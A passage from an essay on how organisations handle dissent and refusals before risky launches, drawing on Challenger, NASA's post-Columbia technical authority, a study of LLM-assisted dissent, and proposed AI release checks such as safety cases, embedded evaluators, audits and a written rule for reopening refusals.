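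In *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues (2021) tried to replicate the finding. They kept their materials and procedure as close to the original as they could, but did not get the original effects. They then ran a second experiment with stronger accountability. FORRT's entry for the original study lists this replication as failed.

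Process accountability still has a clear advantage when disasters are rare. Suppose a reckless manager approves ten launches, each with a 5% chance of disaster. There is about a 60% chance that all ten will avoid one, and anyone judging by results would then see a perfect record. Reviewing the decisions could reveal the problem much sooner. However, managers may learn to produce paperwork that makes a careless decision look careful.

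### Assigned and real dissenters

A devil's advocate is someone a group assigns to argue against its preferred option. In 1990 Charles Schwenk pooled experiments on the method and found that it led to better decisions than relying on an expert's recommendation. But in experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that real dissenters stimulated more original thinking than assigned ones. An assigned dissenter could even lead people to think of more reasons for what they already believed. Perhaps people feel little need to take an objection seriously when they know the speaker was assigned to make it.

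Neither a real dissenter nor a devil's advocate would obviously have helped on the night before Challenger's launch. Thiokol already had real dissenters in Roger Boisjoly, Arnold Thompson and Allan McDonald. A devil's advocate at the start of the teleconference, when Thiokol's position was to wait, would have had to argue for launching.

Real dissenters also take a personal risk, particularly when they are junior. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested whether a language model could help them. They put 96 Korean participants into 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". Each group used a text chat to choose a new team leader and a contractor. Instructions led seniors to favour a safe choice and juniors a bolder one. Juniors believed the seniors would decide their pay.

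Every group made one decision without the model and one with it. In half the groups, the model questioned the majority's view after every eight messages. In the other half, it did the same, but the junior could also send it private objections, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know about this channel. Juniors gave these average ratings on a seven-point scale:

| Junior's rating | No model | Model's own objections | Objections passed on by the model |
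|---|---|---|---|
| Safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience of the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Juniors were happier when the model raised its own objections, partly because they no longer stood out as the only person who disagreed. The private channel was meant to protect them but made them feel worse. Several watched the seniors dismiss their arguments because they seemed to come from a machine. One senior admitted, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Juniors also had to wait for the model's next turn, and by then the discussion might have moved on.

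About 80% of the final decisions followed the seniors' preference, and some juniors complained that the model had not changed the outcome. The tasks had no correct answer, so Lee and colleagues could not test whether groups decided better. Each version of the model was tested with only 12 juniors. The model ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released two years earlier, and people might pay more attention to a newer model.

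The seniors in this experiment were the cautious ones, so the chatbot's objections pushed the groups towards risk. A company that used the same chatbot at a release meeting would have to decide whether the chatbot should challenge refusals as well as approvals. If an engineer thinks a launch is dangerous, having the chatbot raise the concern anonymously removes the main reason to listen, which is that someone who knows the system is worried.

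### Premortems and second-chance meetings

In a premortem, people imagine that a plan has already failed and write down why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in 2007. It takes less than an hour and makes criticism part of the task, so people can raise problems without having to seem difficult.

A 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington mainly showed that people produce more reasons for an event when they treat it as certain. It did not establish that the reasons were correct, though Klein cited it as evidence that imagining an event has happened makes people 30% better at identifying its causes. Klein and colleagues later found that a premortem lowered people's confidence in a plan more than other kinds of criticism did, which is useful if they were overconfident.

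Irving Janis proposed that after a group provisionally agrees, it hold a second-chance meeting where everyone states their remaining doubts and reconsiders the whole question. People who kept quiet the first time may speak up, and a night's sleep between the meetings would help those who were tired. The method itself has had little testing, and Janis's broader theory offers little support for it.

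A second-chance meeting can also undo a good decision. Thiokol's caucus was in effect a second-chance meeting about a refusal, and the company reversed it for the worse. The method would be safer if groups used it before carrying out an irreversible approval and required more than second thoughts to overturn a refusal.

### NASA's technical authority

After the Columbia accident, NASA tried to solve the problem by changing who had power. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority that would set technical requirements and be the only body that could waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently check that each launch was ready. NASA headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for costs or schedules.

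Giving a new body authority over waivers would have meant that Lawrence Mulloy did not decide on the six waivers before Challenger. This goes further than replacing one manager, because the body's members would never have had a launch date to meet. NASA adopted a modified version, with engineering, safety and health authorities who are separate from the programmes they review and can appeal disagreements up to NASA's administrator.

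In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because pieces of foam could still break off its tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He reasoned that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could shelter on the International Space Station. Discovery flew safely in July.

The refusal at least reached the person in charge, unlike Thiokol's. Griffin also had an answer to the most serious objection, the danger to the crew. But he was responsible for both schedule and safety, so the final decision was not independent in the way the board had wanted.

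In February 2009 NASA repeatedly postponed a launch of the shuttle Discovery because a valve had broken on the previous shuttle flight and engineers could not yet say how much damage a fragment might do. Discovery launched in March, after more tests and analysis. NASA refused to launch until it had evidence that addressed the engineers' concern, though managers who remembered the loss of Columbia might have waited even without a technical authority.

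The overall record provides little evidence about the effect. NASA flew 22 more shuttle missions after Columbia and lost none, but at its earlier rate of two losses in 113 missions, it would still have had about a 68% chance of 22 safe flights. NASA had also redesigned parts of the tank and begun inspecting shuttles in orbit, so even a clear improvement could have had several causes.

### Safety cases, evaluators and auditors for AI

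Some proposals in 2026 would require AI developers to write a safety case before starting a large training run. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer has the burden of proof and cannot start training until the case is ready. The developer would also have to make the safety case before spending most of the money, when escalation of commitment should be weakest. But developers cannot test a model before training it, so they would need another safety case before release.

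Safety cases have failed in other industries. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, largely because the people who were supposed to prove the Nimrod was safe already assumed it was. An AI company whose own leaders approve its safety cases could easily make the same mistake.

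A different check is to embed outside evaluators within AI developers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for this in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to doing it. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. Evaluators already inside a developer when testing starts should have more time than the UK's AI Security Institute had with GPT-6 Astra. They might also hear objections that a system card leaves out.

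Working inside the company does not give embedded evaluators the power to stop a release. Unless the company agrees to wait for their conclusions, they will still have to show before the launch date that a model is dangerous. After a few years, they may also come to accept the risks their colleagues accept, as NASA's engineers did with O-ring damage. Rotating them would make this less likely, but they would know the models less well.

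On 29 September 2026, six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Auditors usually check whether an organisation followed its own procedures, so a company could pass even if its procedures put the burden of proof on people who object. The board committee looks more useful for a disputed release, if it hears about the dispute in time. Two members of a similar existing committee at OpenAI defended the release of o1 against staff complaints.

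Illinois has an audit law, which makes outside checks a legal duty. How much such a law affects a release depends mainly on timing. A yearly audit can show that a company ignored its rules months earlier, and that prospect may make managers more careful. An audit can stop a particular launch only if the company needs the auditor's approval first.

| Measure | Who can stop a release | Who has the burden of proof | If the deadline comes first |
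|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case before training | Whoever has to accept the case, but only by stopping the training | The developer | Training waits, unless leaders accept a weak case |
| Embedded evaluators | The company's leaders, unless they give the evaluators a veto | In practice, the evaluators | The company can release the model with tests unfinished |
| Auditor under the accord | The company's leaders or board | The company, but only for having followed its controls | The release goes ahead and the auditor reviews it later |
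| Audit required by law | The auditor or the state, if the law requires approval before release | The company, for whatever the law covers | The release waits only if approval is a condition |

These measures might not have prevented a reversal like Thiokol's. NASA also had formal reviews in 1986, yet its top officials were not told of the refusal. The most useful addition would be a duty to tell the final decision-maker and any outside evaluator about every refusal and reversal before the launch.

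### A written rule for reopening a refusal

A company could also adopt a rule for its own release meetings:

1. A member of the safety panel who refuses a release writes down the danger and the evidence for it.
2. The refusal names the new evidence that would reopen it and who will collect that evidence.
3. The meeting reopens the refusal only when the evidence arrives, or when someone shows that the original evidence was wrong.
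4. The person who refused says in writing whether the new evidence answers the objection. If the two sides still disagree, somebody outside the project decides after reading both statements.
5. If the launch date arrives first, the refusal stands.

Suppose a company plans to release a model on 14 May. Testers get dangerous help from it in 12 out of 200 attempts, and the company's limit is four. On 8 May the panel refuses the release. It says it will reconsider if the same testers succeed no more than four times in 200 new attempts on the final version.

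On 11 May the head of sales reports that a rival will launch on the 15th and that early customers love the model. Both facts are new, but neither is the evidence named as grounds for reversing the refusal, so the refusal stands. On 12 May engineers add a filter. The new tests take four days, so the company misses its date and meets again on the 16th.

The same rule would have made it harder for Thiokol's managers to reverse the engineers' refusal. The engineers could have said they would reconsider only if the forecast became warmer or a test showed that an O-ring at about 29 °F seals in time. The tests of cut O-rings did not meet either condition.

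One way the rule could go wrong is by letting a dangerous model pass by luck. If the testers' true success rate is 3%, above the 2% limit, the model has about a 28% chance of passing one set of 200 attempts. If the company may run the tests three times and keep the best result, the chance rises to about 63%. The panel should therefore fix the number of attempts in advance and count all of them.

If the testers succeed five times, everybody will be tempted to call the result close enough to a pass, as Liang's students did with the valve. The panel could agree beforehand that a near miss counts as a failure and that the model can be retested only after a real change.

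A change that satisfies the objection may also create another danger, as moving the Cuban landing to the Bay of Pigs did. After any substantial change, the panel should review the whole plan again, even though this takes longer than checking only the original fault.

People may avoid refusing once a refusal becomes hard to withdraw. Some of the bank's lenders kept risky borrowers' ratings up for a similar reason. A panel member might speak of "reservations", as Rockwell did about the ice on Challenger's launch tower, and leave the managers to interpret them. To prevent this, the chair could ask each member for a yes or no and treat anything else as a refusal.

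A mistaken refusal will also last longer under this rule. The testers may have misread their results, or named evidence that would take a year to collect. Under the third clause, someone can challenge the original evidence, and the outside decision-maker could replace an impossible condition with a reasonable one. Some needless delays would remain. These are worth accepting when a delay would do little harm compared with the accident it might prevent, but much less so when the model is a security tool that people urgently need.

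Finally, the leaders who want the launch may be able to change the rule. They will have the strongest reason to change it on 13 May, when the refusal is in place and the launch date is a day away. A company can limit this by applying changes only to models that have not yet come before the panel, and by requiring the board to approve any exception in writing before the release.
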